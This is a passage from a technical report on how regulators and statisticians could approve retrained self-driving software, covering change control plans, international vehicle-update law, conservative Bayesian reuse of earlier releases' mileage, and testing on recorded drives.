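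Updating a vaccine for a new strain is a weak model for retraining a self-driving system, although a developer could treat the unchanged network design and training program as the manufacturing process and the new driving data as the new strain. A new strain replaces one known part of the vaccine, while retraining can alter the car's behaviour in any situation. A comparability study also needs laboratory measurements that predict what will happen to patients. The equivalent for driving would be a surrogate measure that predicts how an update will affect injuries, and no published study has yet established one.

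### European devices and the notified body

In the European Union, a maker of medical devices has less freedom to decide for itself. For all but the lowest-risk products, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the maker must tell the notified body about any change that may affect safety or performance. The body then decides whether the device needs a complete new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate, for which the body reviews just the change.

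The EU's AI Act has a provision closer to the American plan. Changes that the maker determined in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as substantial modifications and so need no new assessment. The medical device law has no such exception. Two EU advisory groups recommend interpreting it as if it did, but their guidance is not binding, and Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will follow it. A body that skips a legally required check could later be held liable. The EU also has not said what a plan must contain. The same retrained device might therefore go into use under its plan in the United States while its maker waits for a decision in Europe.

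### Road law at the end of 2026

Most countries outside North America require type approval for vehicles, in which an authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents before the maker sells the model. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) extends type approval to software updates, and the European Union has made the regulation part of its own vehicle approval. An authority first certifies the maker's system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, but the authority can check the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer complies.

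The maker then sorts its own updates. Under UN Regulation 156, it must consider whether an update changes entries in the approval documents, whether the earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval. If any of these applies, the maker goes back to the authority, which can refuse the update. Otherwise, the maker can release the update after recording its purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The authority's power to refuse an update before release therefore depends heavily on how the maker classifies it.

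The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds EU rules for driverless vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, and for automated parking. The maker defines the acceptance criteria, the approval authority or its technical service assesses the system, and Regulation 156 governs the update process. The approval documents include the operating domain, the acceptance criteria, the validation results and their uncertainty. Extending the operating domain to freeways would clearly change these entries. On a literal reading, almost any retrained network would change them too, because its validation results would differ. An authority might instead treat retraining as routine if the design and operating domain stayed the same. A developer with monthly releases would need to know which reading applies.

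The EU also caps the number of vehicles a maker can put on the road, which limits how many people a bad release can reach. It lifted this cap for automated parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), but not for robotaxis.

UN Regulation No. 185, on driverless systems, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. In a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. According to UN News, authorities will audit the safety management system, which must cover the product's whole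 life.

How retraining fits into this is still under discussion. A UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats every retrained network as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again before a controlled update under Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed certifying a maker's "AI management system", covering its data, model development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid special test procedures for AI products and repeated approval of each model update. The two approaches are compatible if the maker does the reassessment itself under a certified process. In an FDA plan, the agency agrees to specific tests and pass marks for a specific device, whereas the Dutch authority would mainly certify that the company has a good procedure for choosing them.

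Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises vehicles to drive themselves and can vary, suspend or withdraw that authorisation. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Because the authorisation specifies the places and circumstances in which the system may drive, a service that expands beyond them needs a new decision. Whether a retrained network in the same places needs one depends largely on detailed regulations that the government has yet to finish. It has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

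China's rules come closest to sorting updates by risk. Under a 2022 notice from the industry ministry, manufacturers must file wireless updates with the ministry before releasing them. An update that doesn't change the vehicle's approved technical parameters can go ahead after filing, but one that does needs evidence that the vehicle still complies. Updates to automated driving functions need the ministry's approval if the system is at Level 3 or above, so the ministry can refuse a robotaxi release. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. The regulators tightened their supervision of updates in 2025, and a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

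No federal agency in the United States approves a release beforehand, and an ordinary update triggers no federal assessment. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but not how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2024, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles after one of them hit a utility pole in Phoenix, and carried out the recall by updating the software.

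Some states do more. California requires permits for driverless service and further approval for changes such as a larger service area. It suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023 after a car dragged an injured pedestrian. Federal policy could change slowly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the UN's draft global rules for driverless systems. NHTSA is also revising its guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and improvements after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance is voluntary and that the comment period runs until July 2027.

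### A specimen plan for three updates

Suppose a company runs robotaxis on the ordinary streets of one city and wants to agree a change control plan with its regulator. It expects to correct its map often, to retrain its network every month, and to open service in a second city that includes freeways. The plan might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| | Map correction | Retrained network | New city with freeways |
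|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Lanes, signs and speed limits within the present service area | New parameters; same design, sensors and operating domain | None under this plan |
| Evidence | Check of the site; simulated trips on every affected route | 16,000 simulations the developer has not seen; track tests; review of each new severe failure | New safety case, freeway tests and supervised driving in the new city |
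| Pass mark | Map matches the site; no new collision or traffic violation | Failure rate at most 0.5 percentage points above the reference release | Agreed with the regulator for this application |
| After a failure | Restore the old map or close the road | Record the result, keep the old release and investigate | No service |
| Who decides | Developer, with records open to inspection | Developer and independent tester must both agree | Regulator |

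The map correction is closest to a narrow device change, because engineers can list the routes it affects and simulate all of them. Its size still needs a limit. If a single update redraws a tenth of the city, the network receives unfamiliar input in many places at once, and the company should test the update as it would a retrained network.

The number of simulations for the retrained network depends on how much the two releases disagree. Suppose they are equally good overall but give different verdicts, pass against fail, on a fraction f of the scenarios. Let δ be the largest tolerated rise in the failure rate. With the same 2.5% error rate and 80% power as in the crash comparison, the number of independent scenarios is approximately

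N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

If verdicts differ on 5% of scenarios and δ is 0.5 percentage points, N is about 15,700. If they differ on 26%, as they did after an average update of the research planner PlanTF, N is about 82,000. A training method that keeps the new network's verdicts close to the old one's therefore reduces the number of scenarios needed to test the new network, and also makes it more predictable.

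If the reference release fails 5% of these deliberately difficult scenarios, the half-point margin allows the new release to fail up to 5.5%, or a tenth more. That increase might be tolerable for hesitant merging but not for hitting pedestrians, and an average over all scenarios could hide which kind of failure had increased. The plan therefore includes a review of each new severe failure. Automatically rejecting any release with a new failure would be simpler but often unworkable. If each of 1,000 essential scenarios had a 0.1% chance of a random failure, a release as good as the old one would pass them all only 37% of the time.

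The second city falls outside the plan for roughly the same reason that a new medical use falls outside an FDA plan. On a freeway at 65 mph, a car has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and a stop that is safe on a quiet street could be deadly in a freeway lane. The company might reasonably ask for a later plan to cover more cities with similar streets, once it has operated in a few and shown that its tests predicted what happened there. Adding freeways at the same time would make those results harder to interpret.

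The FDA's requirement to consider changes together is useful here. If a map correction and a retrained network will reach the cars in the same week, the company should test the combination.

### Can anyone bound a retrained network in advance?

The main objection to the middle column of the table is that it describes a change without limiting it. A new network can fit the description "same design, sensors and operating domain" and still behave differently at a particular junction. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how industrial machinery with AI can obtain official approval, explains the underlying difficulty. A learned system has no specification that links every input to the right output, so engineers can't use the traditional method of tracing a safety requirement to one part of the system. An end-to-end driver, in which one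 network handles everything from sensing to choosing a path, is an extreme case.

The FDA accepts retrained medical software even though, as with a driving system, nobody can list beforehand which of its answers retraining will change. In a device plan, the maker commits to a task, a kind of patient, a test and a pass mark, but does not have to predict each output.

A driving developer can make the same kind of commitment. A company that chooses its measures after seeing the results can usually find one on which the new release looks good. Fixing the outcomes, scenarios and margin beforehand prevents this, even if no one understands how the network works.

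The disagreement is about how much of the possible harm the tests cover. A device that helps people take heart images has a short list of tasks, and a doctor sees the result. A car's movements change what other people do next, dangerous situations are rare and varied, and in a driverless car nobody checks a decision before it takes effect. Tests also tend to cover past failures. If the old network always detected curbs, engineers may have little reason to write many curb tests, and would then miss the problem if a retrained network stopped detecting curbs, as happened with one driving model.

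The FDA's exception for failed tests depends on the maker being able to find the cause of a failure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan, in a paper for UN regulators in October 2026, raised concerns that end-to-end systems make results hard to reproduce and causes hard to find. A developer that can't explain a failure might blame chance and try again. Suppose it trains ten versions, each worse than the old release by exactly the margin, and tests each on fresh scenarios. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. A driving plan should therefore count every attempt, including abandoned ones, and allow a repeat only if the test is shown to have been faulty.

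These points support a plan for retrained networks, but a more cautious one than the FDA's. The regulator would agree on what evidence is enough to begin using a release, but would lack good grounds to predict how the release will behave everywhere. It would therefore need to keep the power to stop the release, and the developer would need to look for failures that the tests did not cover. Locherer and colleagues suggest attaching a measurable limit to each safety claim. If the claim is that a system detects people reliably, for example, missing someone in five consecutive camera frames could count as a violation and start an investigation.

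### Keeping the approver independent

If approval depends this heavily on the tests, it matters who runs them and who judges the results. At Waymo, senior staff decide whether to release an update. They understand the system far better than any outsider, but their employer loses money when a release is late. In Britain and China, a government body can refuse approval, although it may lack the staff or data to challenge the developer's evidence.

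A third party does not automatically solve this. EU law requires notified bodies to assess machinery safety components that use machine learning, but Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that there may be too few qualified bodies, and they find that these bodies have no accepted, concrete method for doing so. Makers also choose and pay their notified body. And an audit of procedures can miss what is in the product. A German notified body had certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP while the company was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone.

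This is a reason to have an outsider test each release as well as audit the company. In the specimen plan, an independent tester keeps the simulation scenarios secret and replaces some of them each month, so the developer can't train its network to pass them. The tester would need access to the developer's simulator, since a general-purpose one may not reproduce the car's sensors correctly. The tester would also have to check that the developer's simulator is realistic. The new UN rules already require makers to show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News. A month between releases should leave enough time for these checks and tests, as long as the developer doesn't submit a new candidate every day.

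Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the driving system and another builds the car, as when Wayve supplies software to a carmaker. A British paper from October 2026 considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every model. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the drawbacks include unclear legal responsibility and the risk that companies withhold information. The carmaker could be formally responsible for an update that only its supplier can evaluate. An approver would need direct access to the supplier's test records and the power to stop the update on every make of car that uses it.

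Independent approval also takes time, and until it is complete, cars keep running the old release with any fault the new one corrects. The plan can therefore allow developers to restrict service without prior approval. A developer that discovers a problem with flooded roads could stop service in heavy rain the same day, then have the tester examine the retrained network before its cars drive in the rain again.

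## Deciding how far the old version's miles count for the new one

Most of the road evidence for a new release comes from earlier releases. If a fleet drives 69 million miles without a death and then switches to a retrained network, the new network starts with no miles. Ignoring the earlier miles seems wasteful when both networks share a design, a car and a safety system. But counting them in full assumes that retraining did not make the system less safe, which the developer has to show.

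### All or nothing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that changing a single line of planning software makes the old miles worthless. They are less strict about sensing software, because what a camera records depends only slightly on how the software then drives. Engineers can run new sensing software on old recordings and check whether it finds the cars and pedestrians that were there, so the recordings can stay useful for testing even if the old safety record does not. Koopman and Wagner are less absolute, but they list software changes during a road-testing campaign among the threats to the campaign's validity, along with driving only "easy" miles.

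Few people openly defend counting all the old miles, but it is easy to do by accident. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat and 65,000 without one. It does not separate the miles by release. That is a fair way to describe past driving, but anyone who cites the total as evidence about the latest release is counting every old mile in full.

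Zhao and colleagues suggest how one might justify counting the old version's miles for the new one. If a simple safety subsystem that doesn't learn prevents most crashes, the car's overall crash rate could stay roughly constant while the learned core changes. They mention an earlier study in which accident rates appeared constant over time, but they don't think this is enough to safely assume a constant rate.

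*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes current practice as implicitly "all-or-nothing". It points out that rules such as the FDA's "substantial equivalence" require a judgement of whether a new product is as safe as an old one, but do not specify how much that judgement should count once new evidence arrives. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to calculate this.

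### Conservative Bayesian inference for one version

The calculation behind RAND's 275-million-mile requirement uses only the miles driven. A Bayesian calculation starts with what the assessor (the person judging the evidence) believed beforehand and updates that belief as miles come in.

Suppose the assessor thinks a car either matches human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or is 100 times safer. The assessor gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, that it is the safer kind. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. The chance of this was 99% for the safer kind and 47% for the human-level kind, so the clean record is 2.11 times as likely from a safer car. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%.

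A real car could have any death rate, so a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of rates. Nobody has the evidence to specify this distribution in detail. The details would hardly matter with data from thousands of crashes, but they can largely determine the result when there have been no deaths.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor to state only the beliefs that evidence can support. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, there are two:

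- The assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than ε, the developer's engineering target.
- The death rate cannot be lower than p₀, the best that any car could achieve, because even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the death rate is at or below some required level p. If the record is clean, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above p. Cars at ε are the least impressive of those that meet the target, and cars just above p are the unacceptable ones most likely to get through the test by luck. The calculation with two kinds of car was therefore already the conservative one. To reach confidence c, the car must drive this many miles without a death:

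n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence (c) that the new version's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate (p). The number of fatality-free miles required depends on θ, the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate (ε). If θ is 90%, the new version needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 50%, it needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and if θ is 10%, it needs 476 million.

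The entire reduction in required miles comes from the starting belief, and 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than people is a very strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence, θ, on how often similar systems with similar verification later proved free of safety faults, on the verification of the safety subsystem, and on simulation. No number of clean miles can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

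*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a useful warning about the word "conservative". The worst-case distribution is merely compatible with what the assessor believes, and it changes with the question. The distribution that is worst for estimating how likely a car is to be as safe as a human differs from the one that is worst for estimating how many deaths to expect. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives answers that are too optimistic.

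### Two versions

Zhao and colleagues carry evidence across an update by adding a belief about how the two versions compare. The old version, A, has driven *a* miles without a death, and the assessor has confidence φ that the new version, B, has a death rate no higher than A's. The researchers ask how many miles, *b*, B must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that B is at least as safe as a human driver.

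The theorem again finds the least favourable prior distribution. It has three possibilities, shown here with θ at 90%:

| Possibility | A's death rate | B's death rate | Prior probability | If φ is 99% | If φ is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions on target | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 | 89% | 70% |
| Both versions bad | p | p | 1 − θ | 10% | 10% |
| Good A, spoiled B | p₀ | p | 1 − φ | 1% | 20% |

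Strictly, the bad rates lie just above p. A's clean miles are evidence against "both versions bad", since a bad A would probably have killed someone. They are no evidence against "good A, spoiled B", because A is excellent in that case too, so only B's own miles can rule it out.

Applying Bayes' theorem to the table and solving for *b* gives

b = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)e^(−pa) + (1 − φ)e^(−p₀a)) / ((φ + θ − 1)e^(−εa)) ] / (p − ε)

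If the result is negative, B needs no new miles. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the beliefs are too weak to guarantee any confidence in B.

In the worked example, A has driven the 69 million miles it needed for its own claim, so e^(−pa) is 0.470 and e^(−εa) is 0.992. Because p₀ is only one death per 10¹⁵ miles, e^(−p₀a) is practically 1. The ratio c / (1 − c) is 19.

If we are certain that B is no worse than A, φ is 1. The fraction is then (0.1 × 0.470) / (0.9 × 0.992), or 0.0526. Multiplying by 19 gives 1, whose logarithm is zero, so B needs no new miles.

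If φ is 99%, the top of the fraction becomes 0.047 + 0.01 and the bottom 0.89 × 0.992, which gives 0.0645. Multiplying by 19 gives 1.23, whose logarithm is 0.204. Dividing that by p − ε gives 18.9 million miles, in line with the paper's figure of about 19 million, so one percentage point of doubt adds about 19 million miles.

At 80%, the paper gives about 170 million miles and the formula 177 million. This seems paradoxical because A, which had no predecessor, needed only 69 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met a very demanding target, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. They also think it may be unwise to ignore A's record and assess B from scratch, though comparing the two results can be informative. If the original reasons for trusting A apply just as well to B, the assessor should state that as a further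 belief.

Running the formula with and without A's record shows how much each old mile is worth:

| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | B's miles with no record for A | B's miles after 69 million clean miles for A | New miles saved per old mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 0.87 |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 0.25 |
| 50% | 310 million | 303 million | 0.11 |

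A fleet driving five million miles a week would take about four weeks to cover 19 million miles and about eight months to cover 177 million. So with monthly releases, the method helps only if the assessor is almost certain that each update does no harm.

That certainty also decreases over several updates. If each of twelve monthly updates has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the confidence that the latest release is no worse than the first could be as low as 88%. Counting the first release's 69 million miles toward the twelfth update would then require about 131 million new miles.

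### When a longer clean record hurts

More death-free miles for A reduce the miles B needs, but only up to a point. With φ at 80%, B's requirement falls to about 161 million miles when A has driven 358 million, then rises as A drives further. If A had driven 10 billion miles without a death, B would need about 258 million.

By 358 million miles, A's record has almost ruled out "both versions bad". Further clean miles mainly help to show whether A is on target or practically perfect. Even a car 100 times safer than human drivers would have about one death in 9 billion miles, so a clean record of that length starts to suggest that A is better still. The table includes a practically perfect A only in the case where the update spoiled B, so these miles begin to count against B. Zhao and colleagues call this case "too good to be true". Eventually B needs one more mile for about every 99 that A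 adds.

With φ at 99%, the same thing happens at much higher mileages. B needs no new miles while A's clean record is between about 93 million and roughly 14 billion miles.

No real fleet is close to such a record, so the rise has little practical importance today. It shows that the worst-case analysis assumes the least favourable answer to anything the assessor leaves unspecified. The theorem allows all the doubt about B to fall on the case where A is nearly perfect, although few engineers would think an update more likely to do damage just because the old version was so good. If an assessor could defend the same φ however good A turned out to be, adding that belief would stop the requirement from growing.

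### Where could 99% confidence come from?

An unchanged safety layer is the most promising source of evidence for a high φ. Suppose engineers have verified a separate system that stops the car before a collision, and the update doesn't touch it. If that layer alone could keep the death rate at its present level whatever the network did, φ could be very high. But if the layer catches 99% of the old network's dangerous mistakes and only 97% of the new network's, three times as many get through, even if both networks make the same number. The developer therefore has to test the layer against the new network's mistakes as well as show that the layer hasn't changed.

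A narrow change is another good reason. A figure of 99% may well be conservative for a corrected speed limit on one street, but it would be optimistic for a retrained network, because many individual verdicts changed when researchers retrained experimental planners.

Retraining raises another problem because φ is the confidence that B is *no worse at all* than A. If retraining shifts the death rate slightly, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it, φ is only 50%, even when the shift is too small to matter. B would then need 303 million miles, more than RAND's test requires of a car with no history. A belief that B is at most 10% worse would be much easier to defend, but it isn't the belief the theorem uses. The non-inferiority tests that a developer might run before release don't supply φ directly either, since they tolerate a margin.

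A record of good updates is only limited evidence that the next one will be good. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 updates make the car worse, a developer would need about 300 good ones in a row, which would take 25 years of monthly releases. The developer would also have to know that each update was good, and no fleet drives enough between releases to measure a change in its death rate.

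Developers might look at a more frequent event instead, such as disengagements, where a human test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Zhao and colleagues had previously fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found them useful for predicting disengagements, but they advise against using such a trend to decide whether a car is safe. A bad update can occur in a generally improving series, and the model's predictions wouldn't reflect it until failures began to appear. Disengagements also depend on the test drivers, who may become less alert as the car improves.

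Zhao and colleagues mention simulation before each release, libraries of regression tests (which check that old abilities still work) and restrictions on training as possible support for a "no worse" claim. None of these gives a number for φ by itself. A practical way to reach one is to list every reason B might be worse and try to answer each. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include this step in safety-argument templates they wrote for Dstl, a British defence research body. They call such reasons "defeaters" and include some for systems that change over time. They acknowledge that turning the remaining doubts into a numerical confidence is still a research topic. For now, 99% is an expert's judgement, and a regulator would be right to ask how often that expert's earlier judgements of 99% had been correct.

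### What one death does to the claim

The two-version theorem assumes that neither version has had a death. It can't be used for injury crashes, because neither version could have had any, and a fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate that drives five million miles a week has about three a week.

Zhao and colleagues do allow for deaths in their one-version theorem. For version A, with 90% confidence in the target, one death raises the requirement for the human-level claim from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. RAND's method needs four times as many miles as theirs when there are no deaths, but only 435 million after one death.

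The increase is so large because the death changes the worst-case distribution. While the record is clean, the least favourable assumption about a good car is that its death rate is exactly at the target. After a death, the least favourable assumption becomes p₀, the lowest rate any car could achieve. A car with that rate would almost never kill anyone, so under this assumption the death counts heavily against the car being good. The requirement therefore depends strongly on p₀, which hardly mattered before the death. If the assessor could defend a p₀ of one death per trillion miles instead of one per 10¹⁵, the requirement would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million.

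The methods still give different results when there are more deaths. To support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 6.4 billion, and the conservative one requires 79 billion.

Zhao and colleagues consider a company that finds no fault after a death, blames bad luck and asks to keep driving until it has enough miles to support its claim again. It would need roughly 1.5 billion more miles without another death, or nearly six years at five million miles a week. If the investigation finds a fault, engineers will change the software, and the assessor then has to judge how far the old record applies to the corrected version. The paper gives no formula for two versions when the record includes a death.

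### From winter to summer

The two-version theorem applies equally to one version in two cities, with φ as the confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed this use of the method in August 2026. Their example is a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue with the same software through spring and summer.

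They count scenarios instead of miles and aim to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. For each season separately, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. This theorem therefore includes a separate prior belief about the target for the new situation, which the 2020 theorem does not.

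In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little.

The exact confidence figures need some caution, because the short paper omits its proof and a simple check gives a lower value. Under the stated assumptions, an assessor could give an 80% chance to a summer failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance to one just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor's confidence would be only 83%, below the supposed minimum.

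The assumption that summer is easier could also be wrong. Better weather means less rain and glare from wet roads, but may bring more children and cyclists onto the streets. The share of difficult scenarios supports the 90% only if the list of them includes the ones this car handles badly. An assessor could hardly claim 90% for a move in the other direction, from summer to winter or from suburbs to a city centre.

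Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave software updates, combined with changes in driving conditions, to future work. Their paper therefore does not give a worked-out method for reusing the old record when a company retrains its network and enters a new city in the same month.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

All these calculations assume the failure count is known. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied what happens when the log records that something failed but not how.

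One study examined a safety monitor that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

The kind of log makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after one failure it can greatly change how much new evidence is needed. In one comparison, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor with a coarse log would ask for roughly 10 billion further correct decisions before restoring the original claim. An assessor who knew the type of mistake, and could set a lower limit on the rate of each type, would ask for about 10 trillion. If that assessor could set a lower limit only on the total failure rate, no number of correct decisions would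 be enough.

These results follow from the same worst-case reasoning as the death calculation. A good monitor might make mistakes almost entirely of one kind and almost never of the other. A mistake of the rare kind would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. A calculation that lumps both kinds together ignores this possibility, so it can be too optimistic even though its method is conservative.

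If a log shows two failures but not their types, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor do the calculation for every possible split (two of one kind, one of each, two of the other) and use the lowest confidence. It's better to record the details from the start. Their sample log labels every decision with the conditions, and they recommend recording the software version too. Even with a detailed log, someone has to judge whether each decision was right. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on a model.

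These details matter especially for updates. If an update is meant to stop the car missing pedestrians at night, the developer needs to know which of the old failures were of that kind and which the update would not have affected. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant updates, unless combined with a method for software that changes.

They also test the assumption that each decision succeeds or fails independently of the last. If the assessor has any doubt about this assumption, a growing record without failures at first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. A poor monitor can go a long time without failing just because conditions stay easy, and the same could be true of a fleet that drives the same quiet streets every day.

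### How medicine borrows old data

Medical statisticians call the reuse of earlier results "borrowing". It particularly interests device makers because a new device often resembles an earlier model that has already been through trials. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) is final. For drugs, the agency published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) in January as a draft for comment, and a trade newsletter, Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), still described it as a draft in June.

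One example in the drug guidance is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents a bowel infection from returning. The main analysis of its Phase III trial formally included data from an earlier Phase II trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. Data from adult trials also helped support the use of two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, in children. FDA reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in adults and children, although it progresses differently.

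According to the guidance, borrowed evidence usually needs to be discounted, because if a children's trial counted the adult results in full, they would often be enough for the trial to succeed however the children responded. A long-running fleet has the same problem, since its old miles can easily outweigh the first few million from a new release.

A power prior is the simplest way to discount the old data. It raises the old data's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the discounting factor. For crash counts, this means multiplying both the old crashes and the old miles by the factor. Suppose the old release had 33 injury crashes in 49 million miles, and the new one has had 15 in its first 5 million. With a factor of 0.2, the old record counts as 6.6 crashes in 9.8 million miles. The combined estimate is 21.6 crashes in 14.8 million miles, or 1.46 per million. The old rate was 0.67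 per million and the new release's own rate is 3.0, so the combined estimate reflects only about a third of the increase, even with the old record heavily discounted.

The power prior is static, which means that it borrows the same amount whatever the new data look like. Dynamic methods borrow less when old and new results disagree. In a mixture prior, the statistician might give a 50% weight to "the old record applies" and 50% to a vague alternative. If the new release had 3 crashes in its 5 million miles, about what the old rate predicts, the weight on the old record would rise to around 70%. With 15 crashes it would fall below 1%, and the estimate would be about 2.6 per million. (The vague alternative here carries as much information as one million miles at the old rate.)

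The FDA says dynamic methods often perform better when old and new data conflict, but involve more choices. It expects a company to justify those choices before the trial and to simulate what would happen if the old data were misleading. It also asks how recent the old data are, whether the outcome was measured differently, and whether standard care has changed since. A self-driving developer could answer the same questions about traffic, crash definitions and operating domains. It could also fix the discount on the old version's miles before the new release goes into service, when it can't yet know which value would give the most favorable result.

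Choosing the size of the discount is harder. In the two-version example, each old mile counted as 0.87 of a new one at 99% confidence in B, and as 0.25 at 80% confidence. A power prior would need a factor in that range or below, and the developer would have to defend it with the same uncertain evidence about what retraining changed. The diabetes reviewers could rely on decades of research into how the disease works in adults and children, but engineers have no comparable knowledge of how two trained networks differ.

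Dynamic borrowing reduces the dependence on that judgement, but only for outcomes frequent enough to reveal a conflict between the old and new data. In the example, the method drops the old record only after 15 injury crashes. A new release would normally have no deaths in its first months, even if it were several times more dangerous than the old one, so the old and new data on deaths would appear to agree and the method would keep borrowing.

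## Testing a new version before it carries passengers

Miles driven by an old release are weak evidence about a retrained network, so the developer needs results from the new network. The developer can get many of these results before the network controls a car in traffic. Developers typically begin with recorded drives and simulation, which are cheap and endanger nobody. They then move to closed courses, to cars in which the new software runs without controlling the car, and finally to public roads with a trained driver ready to take over.

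### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new version and examine its output. This can show, for example, that the new version misses a curb that the old version recognised. Engineers can also check the new version's predictions about other road users, because the recording shows where they went next.

Replaying a recorded drive cannot show what would have happened after the new version acted differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car waited behind a cyclist and the new version would have overtaken. In the recording, the camera stays behind the cyclist, and the oncoming driver reacts to a car that is waiting. Engineers learn that the two versions would act differently, but not whether the new version would have overtaken safely.

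Small differences can also grow. A car that drifts a few centimetres towards the curb gets a slightly unfamiliar view, which may make it steer a little worse and drift further. This never happens in replay, because each new frame shows the road from where the original driver had the car.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to judge a new version by how closely it matches recorded human driving. The researchers, who work at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, compared three versions of a steering network. The version trained only on recorded human driving came closest to the human paths in 1,500 recordings, with an average error of 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for two versions trained in simulators. But it passed only 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests and 8 of 20 lane-change tests in a simulation where the network's steering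 determined the images it received next. The other two versions failed only one test between them, and later steered the cars of 500 users, who remained responsible for the driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) also found that, across seven driving systems, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one had no correlation with how well the systems drove in simulation. Better measures help somewhat. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives more weight to errors in situations where the network is uncertain, which raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial camera views to the recordings and reports a strong correlation with full simulation. But these comparisons mostly use a simulator as the reference, so they show that tests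 on recordings can predict simulation results, which may themselves differ from performance on the road.

### Simulators in which other road users react

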